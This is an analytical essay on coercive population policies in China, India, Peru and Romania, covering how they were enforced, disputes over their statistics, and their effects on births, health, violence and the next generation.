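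Medical statistics show that the pressure to limit births came in waves. Doctors inserted 6.2 million IUDs in 1971 and 14 million in 1973. Between 1978 and 1979, just before the one-child policy, female sterilizations more than doubled to 5.3 million.

Fertility in China fell from close to six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, at least 70 percent of the total decline between 1970 and 2015. Whyte and colleagues have no doubt that coercion was the main reason. But two of them, Wang and Cai, point out elsewhere that fertility in Thailand followed a similar but smoother path with no coercive policy. It seems safe to say that coercion made China's decline faster, but it is harder to know how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

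### Enforcement after 1980

The one-child policy brought much more coercion and, at first, no further lasting fall in births. In 1983 the authorities decided to sterilize one member of every couple with two children and to abort every unauthorized pregnancy. That year they carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilizations and 17.8 million IUD insertions. Yet fertility was higher in 1990 than in 1980 (Whyte 2015, *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*).

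The government had caused part of this problem. Officials now focused so much on the number of children per couple that they neglected late marriage, which had helped to hold down births in the 1970s. A new marriage law in 1980 set the minimum age at 20 for women and 22 for men. These ages were higher than those in the old law, but couples could now insist on marrying earlier than the late-marriage campaign had allowed. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, and many couples started having children sooner. Song's team could not have foreseen this because their projections kept the distribution of mothers' ages constant.

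Resistance in the countryside forced the government to relax the limits. From 1984, most rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second. This eased the conflict, but it also made the preference for sons part of the rules. Still, if everyone had obeyed the local regulations in force in the late 1990s, close to two-thirds of the population would have had only one child.

Responsibility for enforcement then moved from local birth planning workers, most of them middle-aged women, to Communist Party secretaries and other powerful officials. Under the "one-veto rule", an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or even their job. In one respect, this went further than the sterilization quotas India had set for its officials in the 1970s, because success at everything else, including economic growth, could not make up for a missed birth target. Birth control operations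 rose sharply again in 1991.

Fertility fell below replacement at about this time. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the later decline to economic development. China's neighbours reached similar rates without forced abortions.

### Two children with a gap between them

According to Whyte, Greenhalgh and the demographer John Bongaarts calculated in 1985 that China could have stayed under its official target of 1.2 billion people in 2000 if it had kept a two-child limit and a minimum marriage age of 25. By that calculation, the government did not need the extra coercion to meet its own target. Yicheng county, in Shanxi province, did have a two-child policy while most of the country had stricter rules.

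Dessalles and Chou later modelled a purer version of the idea, in which women may have any number of children but must wait a fixed time after each birth. They separate women who have never had a child from mothers, and track the age of each mother's youngest child. A mother's birth rate is zero until the wait is over, then returns to normal for her age. Using Chinese data from around 1980, they find that the population eventually shrinks if the gap between births is longer than about 20 months. Most of the effect comes from the first few years of delay, and a very long delay amounts to a one-child policy because women reach menopause before the wait is over.

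The 20-month figure is probably much too low. The birth rates in the model come from a time when the government already demanded four-year gaps between births, so the calculation partly counts the same delay twice.

The model is more useful for showing how people's responses change the result. Dessalles and Chou suppose that mothers try to catch up once the wait is over. They multiply a woman's normal birth rate by the number of children she could still have expected without the rule, divided by the number she can expect with it. If the rule halves that number, she becomes twice as likely to have a child in any given month. Lengthening the wait then reduces the population less, and waits of ten and twenty years lead to almost the same population a century later. Women might also start having children younger, which would weaken the policy further. Dessalles and Chou think people would have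 accepted spacing more readily than a one-child limit, but someone would still have had to decide what happened to a woman who became pregnant too soon.

### The claim of 400 million prevented births

Chinese officials have long said that their policy prevented 400 million births. The figure goes back to a study in the late 1990s that the birth planning commission sponsored. Its researchers drew a straight line through the birth rate from 1950 (37.0 per 1,000 people) to 1970 (33.4) and extended it to 1998, where it reached 28.4. The real rate that year was 15.6. They attributed the whole gap in every year since 1970 to birth planning, which gave a total of 338 million prevented births.

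The straight line fit poorly even in the years it covered, because birth rates had plunged during the Great Leap famine and then shot up to 43.4 in 1963. Whyte and colleagues compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory programme. By 1998, the average rate in those countries had fallen to 22.0, which removes half of the supposed gap for that year. China's economy also grew faster than theirs, so its birth rate would probably have fallen further than theirs without compulsion.

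The official estimate of births prevented grew as it became more useful. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) describes a birth-planning commission that was fighting for survival in the mid-2000s. The 2000 census had shown fertility well below replacement, but the commission rejected the result and insisted that births might soon rebound. In 2004 a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers proposed phasing out the one-child policy. In 2006 the minister in charge announced that birth planning had prevented 400 million births since 1970. By the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, officials had moved the starting date to 1980 but kept the same total, which also credited the one-child policy with the fall in births during the 1970s.

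Daniel Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau who published independently, defended a figure of this size in 2017. He estimated that all the restrictions since 1970 had kept China's population 360 to 520 million lower than it would otherwise have been. Hvistendahl (2017) reports in *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* that Goodkind assumed fertility would have jumped from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.0 in 1980 without the one-child policy, as couples married earlier and had the children they had put off. Wang and Cai replied that his totals required a jump to 4.6, a jump they called absurd.

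Goodkind is right that lifting the restrictions of the 1970s could have released some postponed births, and fertility did rise for a time in the early 1980s. But a jump to 4.0 in a single year is very large. When the American baby boom began, fertility rose by less than 0.5 between 1945 and 1946. Greenhalgh doubts that anyone can separate the effects of the policy from those of social change, because each influenced the other.

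### Did the mathematics cause the policy?

Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song redefined the population problem, offered one child for all as the solution, and persuaded the leaders that they had no alternative. The timing fits this account, since the leaders set their population target and adopted the policy within nine months of the first presentation by Song's team. Greenhalgh also argues that Song's scientific authority broke a political deadlock over how strict the policy should be.

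Whyte and colleagues attribute the one-child policy more to China's leaders. The leaders were already considering it in 1978, before Song's team had produced any projections, because they wanted income per person to grow faster. Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth planning, pushed hard for it. The staff, records and methods of coercion had been in place since the early 1970s. Olsder also believes China would have adopted the policy without his conversation with Song, though perhaps in a slightly different form or at another time.

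These accounts conflict less than they seem to. China would almost certainly have kept limiting births in 1980 without Song. The projections probably mattered most in the choice between a one-child and a two-child limit, which was still open. They made the one-child limit look like the result of a calculation, although the result depended on a target that Song's team had chosen. Liang's objection about rural families was easier to dismiss because the equations did not include it.

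In 1975 Olsder's professor, Huibert Kwakernaak, wrote a paper that treated population policy as a control problem and used Dutch demographic data, but no Dutch government tried to limit how many children people had. Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, traces the policy's core ideas to Western science and objects to American portrayals of it as simply the product of a repressive communist regime. But the same ideas did little harm in the Netherlands, where voters could vote out a government that tried to act on them.

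The lack of such checks also made the policy hard to stop. Its designers had presented it as an emergency measure meant to last about 30 years. Greenhalgh says that Chinese leaders came to see it as a terrible mistake because of the brutality of enforcement and the damage to families, but felt unable to admit this publicly. The commission that measured the results would also lose its purpose if the policy ended.

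### From limiting births to encouraging them

On 29 October 2015, the Communist Party announced that all couples could have two children. Golley points out in *Population and the Economy* that this did not end population control. Couples who wanted a third child still faced penalties, and in Xinjiang the authorities soon tightened birth control among Uyghurs. The national limit rose to three in 2021.

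Births did not recover. China had 14.7 million in 2019, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) reports that births rose slightly to 9.54 million in 2024, then fell to 7.92 million in 2025. The fertility rate was about 1.1 in 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026), and in 2025 the country had nearly 29 million more males than females. The effect that once made the population grow even at low fertility now works in reverse. Partly because of the one-child policy, few girls were born in the 1990s and 2000s, so there are now fewer women to become mothers.

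The government now pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three. More than 25 million children had received the money for 2026 by August, according to Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026), and the final year of kindergarten is free. China, which once fitted millions of women with IUDs, has also begun taxing condoms, Arab News reports. The subsidy started only in 2025, too late to have had much effect on that year's births. But Reuters reports that marriages fell by about 7.5 percent in the first half of 2026, which is a bad sign for births over the next few years.

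Yang Zekun, a researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, argues in China Daily's *Strategic call to cushion demographic changes* (2026) that the trend can still be adjusted through cheaper childcare, more time for families and a change in beliefs about marriage and children. Officials have found it much harder to make couples want a child than to force a woman to end a pregnancy, although in Olsder and Strijbos's model raising births is no harder than lowering them.

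In *China*, Ford (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that the country's population could fall to 800 million by 2100. Song's team had wanted it to be 700 million or fewer by 2080. China's leaders now worry that a shrinking, ageing population will strain the social insurance system and hold back the economic growth that the one-child policy was meant to protect.

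## What happened when officials were given sterilization quotas?

Between April 1976 and March 1977, Indian doctors sterilized about 8.3 million people. The central government had asked for about 4.3 million. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) reports that about 6.2 million of the operations were vasectomies. No national law required anyone to be sterilized, but the government gave officials quotas, which they passed down to people with less power.

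India had run a family planning programme since 1951 and had set annual targets since 1966. Planners in Delhi started from the birth rate they wanted, 25 per 1,000 people, and calculated how many sterilizations and other contraceptives it would take. Sterilizations were a proxy for births prevented, and a poor one even then. *India's Population Policy* (Gulhati 1977) cites a survey of seven districts of Uttar Pradesh in 1968–69. Of the men who had undergone vasectomies, 62 percent had a wife aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. Many of these couples would have had few more children anyway. In one district, official records for 1966 listed 14 percent of the men as over 50, but a researcher who checked on the spot found that 49 percent were.

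In June 1975, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. Her government jailed opponents without trial and censored the press. Her younger son, Sanjay, held no government office but had great influence and made family planning the centrepiece of his own programme. In April 1976, a new population policy allowed states to make sterilization compulsory and tied 8 percent of their central aid to family planning results. The policy ruled out nationwide compulsion "for the time being" only because India lacked the doctors and administrators to carry it out. Maharashtra's legislature passed a compulsory sterilization bill, but India's president never approved it.

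### How the targets grew

In 1975–76, the states together slightly exceeded a target of 2.5 million sterilizations. The health ministry raised the target by 71 percent for the following year, even for the states that had missed the lower one. Most state governments then raised it again. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a paper based on the records of a later official inquiry, calculates that the states' own targets were more than double the ministry's, which puts them at about 9 million operations in all.

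The table combines these state targets with the totals in India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025).

| State | Done in 1975–76 | Central target for 1976–77 | State's own target | Done in 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 1,500,000 | 837,000 |
| Bihar | 165,531 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 680,000 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 165,163 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 741,713 |
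| Punjab | 53,083 | 46,500 | 250,000 | 139,905 |

Uttar Pradesh carried out more than twice as many sterilizations as the central government wanted, but fell 44 percent short of the state's own, higher target. A district there could double its share of the central target and still appear to have failed because it missed the state's.

None of these figures came from an estimate of how many people wanted to be sterilized. Gulhati writes that chief ministers "vied with each other" to raise their targets. Delhi's officials were determined to stay ahead of neighbouring Haryana, and some district officers won gold medals for their results. Gemma Scott recounts in *Gender and Power* that when states passed their targets, the central government wrote to congratulate them and urged them to carry on.

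The results also depended on how close a state was to Sanjay Gandhi in New Delhi. In a 1979 study of the campaign, Davidson Gwatkin found that the distance from New Delhi to a state's capital explained two-thirds of the variation in performance between states. Distance had made no difference before the campaign, according to *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* (Sur, 2021). Haryana, which borders Delhi, carried out 222,000 sterilizations against a central target of 52,000. Kerala, in the far south, narrowly missed its target. The sudden importance of distance is hard to explain if most of the people sterilized were volunteers.

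### Quotas for teachers and clerks

Andhra Pradesh divided its quota of 600,000 sterilizations among 22 districts. Each primary health centre had to produce 75 cases a month. A nurse-midwife had to find 50 people in ten months, and a schoolteacher 20 in a year. Bihar listed school superintendents, supply inspectors and village-level workers among those who should help. Few of them knew much about contraception, but villagers depended on them. Gulhati notes that revenue officers and staff who controlled farm credit had already become more prominent in the programme than family planning workers, because they had more leverage.

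Officials who missed their quotas could lose their pay or their jobs. Uttar Pradesh made finding people for sterilization part of every government employee's duties and threatened to stop the salaries of those who failed. Bihar stopped paying primary school teachers who missed their targets, and Assam ordered the dismissal of all underperforming family planning educators. Rajasthan decided to record the results in the confidential reports that helped determine promotions. China's one-veto rule later tied promotions to family planning results in a similar way.

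Government employees were also easy to sterilize. Haryana ordered those with three or more children to have the operation by the end of October 1976. Gemma Scott quotes an order that refused to exempt employees who used condoms or whose wives had IUDs. Sterilizing these employees would do little to reduce births, since the couples were already using contraception, but each operation would count towards the target.

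### Payments, penalties and force

People with two children or fewer received 150 rupees for being sterilized, those with three received 100, and those with more received 70. These were large sums for a poor family. The incentives became hard to distinguish from threats as states also withheld housing, loans, maternity leave and free medical treatment from people with too many children who refused the operation. Some people lost their ration cards.

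In June 1976, Delhi's government hospitals began charging patients with more than two children unless they or their spouse had a sterilization certificate. In a 1977 book excerpted by Scroll.in, the journalists John Dayal and Ajoy Bose describe how staff at Hindu Rao Hospital put up a table in the car park to recruit people from the queue. The staff would lose their salaries if they missed their quota. They told an old man with a fever that he could not have medicine until he agreed to a vasectomy. He was over 55, and his wife had died in the same hospital five days earlier. A senior doctor intervened and let him see a doctor for free.

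Other officials used whatever power they had over people. Ticket inspectors offered passengers without tickets a vasectomy instead of a fine or jail, and some teachers threatened to lower the marks of pupils whose parents refused sterilization. Police in Karnataka used a law against begging to send arrested beggars to hospital for sterilization. Most of the victims were men because a vasectomy was quicker than sterilizing a woman and needed less care afterwards. Men were also easier to find at work and in public places.

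The best-known case of outright force took place in late 1976 in Uttawar, a Muslim village in Haryana. The villagers had asked to delay the sterilizations until after the harvest. Officials cut the electricity and invented charges of illegal gun ownership. Police then raided the village with rifles and tear gas and took about 180 men to be sterilized. One man had only one child, a daughter, and the doctor refused to operate on him until the police insisted.

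Poor people, low-caste Hindus, Muslims and members of tribal communities suffered most. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* cites a report that officials often let richer people go, and that some of those richer people paid a poorer man to take their place.

In September 1976, the states recorded 1.7 million sterilizations, as many as in an average year of the previous decade. By the end of October, they had passed the central government's target for the year. Gulhati argues that the new payments could not have worked so quickly, so only widespread pressure could explain the increase, if it was real. Officials whose salaries depended on the figures had good reason to inflate them, although Singh and Vincent think they did so only to a limited extent.

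After Gandhi's opponents replaced her government, they appointed a retired chief justice, J.C. Shah, to investigate the Emergency. His commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilized. Her opponents had an interest in what the commission found, but much of its evidence came from officials' own orders and letters.

### How the 1977 election ended the campaign

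While the Emergency lasted, people had few ways to object. Some men slept in the fields to avoid the recruiters, and others stayed away from markets and hospitals. Protest could lead to more forced sterilizations. After riots in Muzaffarnagar in October 1976, police seized rickshaw drivers and stallholders and forced them to have vasectomies. When the riots continued, they rounded up more people, including two men over 75 and two boys under 18.

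On 18 January 1977, Gandhi unexpectedly called an election and released most of the opposition's leaders, apparently because she thought they were too divided to beat her. Once people could speak freely, it became clear how angry they were, and the government withdrew many of the measures before the vote. Bansi Lal, one of Sanjay's closest allies, asked the people of Haryana for forgiveness. In March, Gandhi's Congress party lost every seat in Haryana, Delhi, Himachal Pradesh, Punjab and Uttar Pradesh.

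Congress gained seats in the south, where Sanjay had less influence. This mostly fits the idea that the sterilizations decided the election, though Congress also gained in Andhra Pradesh, which had exceeded its central target by 85 percent. Voters in the north had other grievances, including mass arrests and slum clearances. But sterilization was a major election issue, and the new Janata government rejected compulsion and renamed the programme "family welfare". When Gandhi later returned to power, she did not restart the sterilization campaign.

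The election is the main reason India's campaign lasted about ten months, compared with 35 years for China's one-child policy. But Gandhi had already postponed the election once and could have done so again. By the time she called it, most of the 8 million operations had taken place, and doctors at the time did not perform vasectomy reversals.

The campaign seems to have had little effect on births. Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, compare birth rates in the first and second halves of the 1970s. The rates fell in every state, but no faster where officials had sterilized more people. This is a crude test that could miss a small effect, but Singh and Vincent also found no fall in fertility in household surveys. One likely reason is that fewer couples used any contraception just after the Emergency. Officials later shifted from sterilizing men to sterilizing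 women. By 2015–16, 36 percent of Indian women relied on their own sterilization as contraception, while only 0.3 percent relied on their husband's.

### The effect on vaccination

Pelras and Renk studied whether the campaign had made parents less willing to use health services. They measured coercion in each state as the number of sterilizations above the central government's target, divided by that target. A state that met its target exactly scores 0, and one that performed twice as many sterilizations scores 1. Haryana has the highest score, about 3.3.

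The study used a 1982 survey of rural households covering about 9,000 children in 16 states. It compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and checked whether the gap was wider in states with more coercion. It also compared younger and older children in the same village. Fixed traits of a family or village, such as its distance from a clinic, therefore could not explain the result.

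For each extra point on the coercion scale, a child born after the campaign began was about 14 percentage points less likely to have had any vaccine (the survey average was 75 percent). The child was also about 7 points less likely to have had the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (the average was about 20 percent). Hospital births also fell.

The result for receiving any vaccine is the strongest. The other two are less certain, and hospital births rose slightly just after the Emergency. The study compares only 16 states, so another change in the most coercive ones could distort its results. Pelras and Renk found no sign that those states had cut back on clinics or health workers. Mothers there breastfed for as long as before, which suggests they were no less concerned about their children's health. Lost trust in health services is the most plausible remaining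 explanation, although the survey did not measure trust directly.

Sur looked for the same effect four decades later, in a national survey from 2015–16. States with more sterilizations in 1976–77, relative to the year before, had lower vaccination rates. But they might have had low rates anyway, because they were poorer or worse run. To get around this, Sur used Gwatkin's finding about distance from Delhi. If distance affected vaccination only through the sterilization campaign, comparing nearer and more distant states would show the campaign's effect. Sur estimated by this method that average exposure to the campaign lowered a state's rate of full vaccination by about 8 percentage points. The average rate was 32 percent.

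Sur also found more home births in the more exposed states. Mothers there were more likely to say that they did not trust hospitals or that their families would not allow a hospital birth, but no more likely to complain of cost or distance.

Sur's assumption about distance is hard to accept because the states near Delhi differ from those in the south in many ways that could affect vaccination, including women's education. Sur shows that distance did not predict sterilizations before 1976, but distance could still matter in other ways. Sur's estimate for child deaths is also suspiciously large. Average exposure supposedly raised the share of children who had died before the age of five by 2.7 percentage points, when the overall share was only 4.5 percent. Pelras and Renk's study is more convincing because it compares children within the same families, soon after the event.

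None of this damage appeared in the campaign's totals. A teacher who brought in twenty men got credit for twenty, whether they came willingly or the police dragged them in. If one of those men refused three years later to have his child vaccinated, nobody's total went down. The health ministry itself bore some of the damage, because the national immunization programme it launched in 1978 relied on many of the same health workers. By the time anyone could measure the loss of trust, the campaign was over. In 2002, during a polio outbreak in northern India, some Muslim parents refused the vaccine because of a rumour that it would make their children sterile.

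### The effect on violence

Singh and Vincent studied whether the campaign made men more violent. They collected police records from 1972 to 2013 for 199 of India's roughly 360 districts. They counted a district as highly coercive if the share of couples sterilized in 1976–77 was more than about 4.4 times the share in the previous year. Then they compared how crime changed in these districts and the others.

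Murders rose more in the highly coercive districts than in others, by about 8 per million people a year, or 17 percent of the average rate. Reported rapes also rose more there, by about 7 per million, or 33 percent. Theft and other property crimes did not rise in the same way. The gap in murders lasted until 2006.

The murder figures are more reliable than the rape figures, because the police hear about most murders but only some rapes. A rise in reported rapes could partly reflect more women coming forward. The highly coercive districts were also already less literate than the others, and there are only four years of records from before the campaign to check whether crime was following the same trend in both groups. The results hold when Singh and Vincent adjust for literacy, caste and religion, but they had to leave out many districts with incomplete records.

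The cause of the increase is less certain than the increase. Singh and Vincent suggest that forced vasectomies humiliated men and threatened their sense of masculinity, and that some responded with violence. But most of the people arrested for these crimes in later decades were too young to have been sterilized in 1976, so the effect would have to pass from fathers to sons or through whole communities. Surveys show that people in the more coercive districts were more accepting of violence against wives decades later, which supports the theory but does not show how the attitudes spread.

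### Peru and the question of consent

Peru's government ran a large sterilization programme from 1996 to 2000, under President Alberto Fujimori, and health workers there also had targets to meet. The programme fell most heavily on people who were poor, rural or Indigenous. Particle.news' *Inter-American Court Holds Peru Liable for Forced Sterilization Death in Fujimori-Era Program* reports that more than 314,000 women and 24,000 men were sterilized.

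How many of the women consented is still disputed. The Fletcher School's *Kimberly Theidon testifies before Inter-American Court of Human Rights* describes more than 300,000 women as forcibly sterilized, which is nearly every woman who had the operation. Pelras and Renk put the number at about 270,000. Carranza Ko (2026), in *The Celia Ramos Ruling and the Long Fight for Justice in Peru*, refers more cautiously to thousands of victims. Some women probably wanted the operation, since the programme also made contraception easier to get. Pelras and Renk cite research that found the programme improved infant survival and breastfeeding overall, but brought few such benefits to the Indigenous women who were sterilized.

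A signed form does not prove that a woman consented freely if a nurse with a quota pressed her to sign it, or if nobody explained that the operation was permanent. Voluntary and forced sterilizations are also hard to tell apart in India. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 whether the government's records separated the two during the Emergency, the minister gave targets and totals for each state but did not break them down that way.

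Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three, had her fallopian tubes tied in 1997 at a rural health post that lacked proper equipment. She had a severe allergic reaction and died after 19 days in hospital. At a hearing before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in May 2025, the two sides argued over whether she had freely agreed to the operation and how much the pressure built into the whole programme should count, according to Verfassungsblog's *Forced Sterilizations on Trial* (2025).

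On 5 March 2026, the court held Peru responsible for her sterilization and death. According to PILA's *Inter-American Court of Human Rights finds Peru responsible for death* (2026), the court found that health workers had pressured her and that the state had violated her rights to life, health and information, among others. It ordered Peru to pay reparations and investigate those responsible. This was the court's first ruling on Peru's programme. The judges treated the programme as a coercive state policy, which should help other women who signed a form under pressure. They did not have to decide how many of the other 314,000 women had given real consent.

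## What happened when Romania forced births up?

Ten years before India's sterilization campaign, Romania began using the same kinds of pressure to raise births. Nicolae Ceaușescu became leader of the Communist Party in 1965, and in October 1966 he issued Decree 770, which outlawed most abortions. The decree stayed in force until his overthrow in December 1989.

Romania had allowed abortion on request since 1957. The operation cost the equivalent of two or three dollars, while contraceptives were hard to find, so most couples who wanted to limit their families relied on abortion. By the mid-1960s, doctors performed about 1.1 million abortions a year, or four for every birth. Horga, Gerdts and Potts, in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, put the lifetime average at 3.9 per woman, the highest ever recorded. This reliance on abortion gave the government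 unusual power over the birth rate, because one decree could take away the country's main method of birth control.

Romania's fertility rate had fallen to 1.9, and the leadership feared a shortage of workers for its new industries. Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*, a Library of Congress account, finds little sign of a crisis. Births exceeded deaths by 6 per 1,000 people in 1965, twice East Germany's figure. According to *Decree No. 770 of 1966 from the Feminine Perspective*, the debate before the decree included a proposal for more nursery places. Ceaușescu was more radical, arguing that legal abortion encouraged prostitution and divorce.

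### What the decree changed

Abortion remained legal for women over 45, women with four children, women whose lives were in danger, victims of rape or incest, and women whose child was likely to have a congenital disease. The decree did not forbid couples to use contraceptives, but the state stopped importing them and made hardly any, and they gradually disappeared from pharmacies.

Other measures went with it. Men and women who were childless after 25 paid an extra tax of 10 to 20 percent of their income, whether or not they were married, while parents of three or more children paid 30 percent less income tax. Courts granted 28 divorces in 1967, down from 26,000 the year before. The cash payments were small, according to *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility* (Pop-Eleches, 2009). Mothers got a single grant of about $85, roughly a month's wage, and the monthly allowance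 for each child rose by $3.

The decree took families by surprise, and the government put police in hospitals to enforce it. Doctors performed 52,000 legal abortions in 1967. Births rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967. The table gives the fertility rates from Horga and colleagues.

| Period | Children per woman | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the decree | 1.9 | On request |
| 1967–68 | 3.6 | Restricted |
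| 1970 | 2.9 | Restricted |
| 1980–84 | 2.2 | Restricted |
| 1985–89 | 2.3 | Restricted further |
| 1990 | 1.8 | On request |
| 1993–94 | 1.4 | On request |

### How couples got around it

The birth rate fell after 1968 because people found other ways to avoid having children. Some bought smuggled contraceptives. Many women had illegal abortions, which by the 1980s cost as little as a carton of Kent cigarettes. Others got official permission for an abortion. In 1983 the state recorded 421,386 abortions and 321,489 births, and Ceaușescu complained that only about 9 percent of the abortions had a proper medical justification. *Women's health and reproductive rights*, based on interviews with 50 women, concludes that their efforts to control their fertility prevailed over public policy, whatever the risk to their health.

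The government responded with closer supervision. From 1974, a prosecutor and an interior ministry official had to attend the medical boards that approved abortions. In the mid-1980s, "demographic command units" made sure that women had gynaecological examinations at work, to detect pregnancies early and check that they continued. These were supposed to be monthly. A woman who missed one could lose her medical care and pension rights, according to Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* (2026). Officials investigated miscarriages as possible crimes and questioned childless couples about their sex lives. Counties competed for the highest birth rate, much as Indian states had competed over sterilizations.

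*Family and Population Reproduction During Communism* (Dumănescu and Bolovan, 2022) traces the changes to the decree. In 1972 the government lowered the age at which women qualified for a legal abortion to 40, and ten years later it raised the age to 42. In December 1985 it returned the age to 45, required younger women to have five children instead of four to qualify, and banned contraceptives outright.

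All this had a modest effect on births. The birth rate rose from 14.3 per 1,000 people in 1983 to 16 in 1985, and the increase was over by 1988. Recorded abortions changed much more, falling to fewer than 200,000 a year. Dumănescu and Bolovan calculate that about a quarter of a million pregnancies a year disappeared from the statistics. They think most of these never happened, because couples had become better at preventing pregnancy. But some must have ended in illegal abortions, since the death rate from abortion peaked in 1989.

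### Deaths and abandoned children

Maternal deaths rose from 85 per 100,000 births in 1965 to about 170 in 1989, the highest rate in Europe. *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* (Benson, Andersen and Samandari, 2011) attributes 87 percent of the 1989 deaths to abortion. Deaths from other complications of pregnancy and childbirth kept falling, so worse maternity care cannot explain the increase. Many people who performed illegal abortions had no medical training and used unsterile metal tools or toxic substances. Women with severe bleeding or infections often delayed going to hospital because they had broken the law. The new government legalized abortion within days of Ceaușescu's fall, and the maternal death rate halved in a year.

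The usual estimate is that about 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions under the decree. Our World in Data could not find a solid source for this figure and checked it with a rough calculation. Abortion killed an average of about 100 women for every 100,000 births between 1966 and 1989, which comes to some 9,500 deaths.

Parents who could not support another child sometimes gave it up to the state. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation’s Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) cites unofficial estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 children were abandoned or placed in institutions. The orphanages were dirty and badly understaffed. *Controversies in autism* describes a study of 144 Romanian children whom British families adopted before the age of three and a half. About 9 percent of those from institutions showed behaviour resembling autism, compared with none of 52 children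 adopted within Britain. A quarter of the affected children no longer showed it by the age of 11. Even if abortion had been legal, poverty would have led some parents to give up their children.

### The children of the decree

The babies of 1967 started school in a year group almost twice the size of the one before, yet on average they had more schooling and better jobs than children born just before the ban. *The Impact of an Abortion Ban on Socioeconomic Outcomes of Children* (Pop-Eleches, 2006) shows that this comparison is misleading because educated women in cities had been the most likely to have abortions, so the ban raised the share of babies with educated mothers.

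Suppose that 30 percent of children born before the ban have well-educated parents and spend 13 years in school, while the rest spend 9. The average is 10.2 years. After the ban, crowded classrooms reduce every child's schooling by 0.2 years, but the share with well-educated parents rises to 42 percent. The average rises to about 10.5 years, even though both groups get less schooling than before. The years of schooling are invented, but the two shares are close to those in a survey that Köksal and colleagues used. When Pop-Eleches compared children from similar backgrounds, those born after the ban had done worse at school and at work.

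The burden later shifted towards less educated women, who probably found it harder to get contraceptives or a safe illegal abortion. Among women born around 1930, those with little schooling had about half a child more than the others. Pop-Eleches found that this gap had grown to about one child among women born around 1950, who spent nearly all their fertile years under the decree.

The larger generation also committed more crimes in total. But Hjalmarsson, Mitrut and Pop-Eleches found no significant rise in the crime rate once they adjusted for the number of people born each month (*The Impact of Abortion on Crime and Crime-Related Behavior*).

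Köksal and colleagues studied how these children formed families of their own. They compared people born shortly before June 1967, when the first babies conceived too late for a legal abortion arrived, with people born shortly after. In the 2011 census, women born after that date had married about four and a half months later on average and were 1.6 percentage points less likely to be married. A likely reason is that Romanian women usually married men about three years older, so women from the 1967 generation had to look for husbands among the much smaller generations before it.

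In a smaller survey, the delay in marriage was about a year and was concentrated among women whose parents had little education. The survey data cannot separate the effect of the shortage of older men from the effects of overcrowded housing or growing up unwanted. Gutierrez (2019), in *The Inter-Generational Fertility Effect of an Abortion Ban*, found that people whose mothers were affected by the ban had a lower demand for children themselves. If so, fewer births in the next generation offset some of the increase the decree caused.

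### Did the decree raise births?

The fertility rate doubled in 1967, but women did not necessarily have more children over their lives, because a woman who had an unplanned baby in 1968 could avoid a later pregnancy. Geruso and Spears (2026) argue in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that pronatalist policies can greatly change annual fertility figures while barely changing how many children women have in total. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), they compare Romania with Bulgaria, which was also communist but had no such decree. Romanian women had slightly larger families to begin with, and the gap did not keep growing under the decree.

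The demographer Lyman Stone, who favours pronatalist policies, disagrees. In *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil* (2026), he objects to relying on Bulgaria alone and compares Romania with the average of several neighbours. Romanian women who spent most of their fertile years under the decree had more children than women of the same generation in any of those countries. Pop-Eleches reached a similar result by comparing Romania with Hungary. The decree raised lifetime births by about 0.5 children per woman, or 25 percent, among those who lived under it longest.

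Stone is probably right that the policy raised lifetime births, although the size of the effect depends on the countries chosen for comparison. Half a child per woman is still much less than the 1.7 by which the annual rate rose in 1967–68. The gain also depended on keeping the decree, since the rate fell below its old level in the first year after repeal.

Stone also argues that cash payments caused part of the rise in births. Between 1966 and 1970, the rate of third births rose by 165 percent, fourth births by 208 percent and fifth births by 53 percent. Women with four children could still have a legal abortion, so Stone credits the subsidies with the rise in fifth births, but contraceptives had become scarce for these women too. Stone estimates that cash raised fourth births by about 40 percent, because they rose by some 40 percentage points more than third births, which came with much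 smaller payments. Measured as a ratio, the difference is only about 16 percent, because fourth births rose to 3.08 times their old rate and third births to 2.65 times.

The timing of the fall in 1990 points more strongly to abortion. Births dropped by about 30 percent starting in July, six months after legalization. That is when the effect should appear if women have abortions in the first three months of pregnancy. Stone says the new government abolished nearly all family subsidies almost overnight, but Pop-Eleches cites a World Bank study that found no major change to maternity and child benefits in the first three years.

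### Did it make people better off?

The title of Stone's essay treats whether the decree raised births and whether it was right as separate questions. Stone thinks scholars play down the effect on births because they fear that another government will copy the policy. Playing down the effect would be a weak argument against coercion, since it would fail wherever coercion worked. In a 1975 survey, Romanians wanted 2.22 children on average, which Stone notes was well below the fertility rate in the late 1970s. To the extent that the decree worked, it did so largely by making women have children they did not want.

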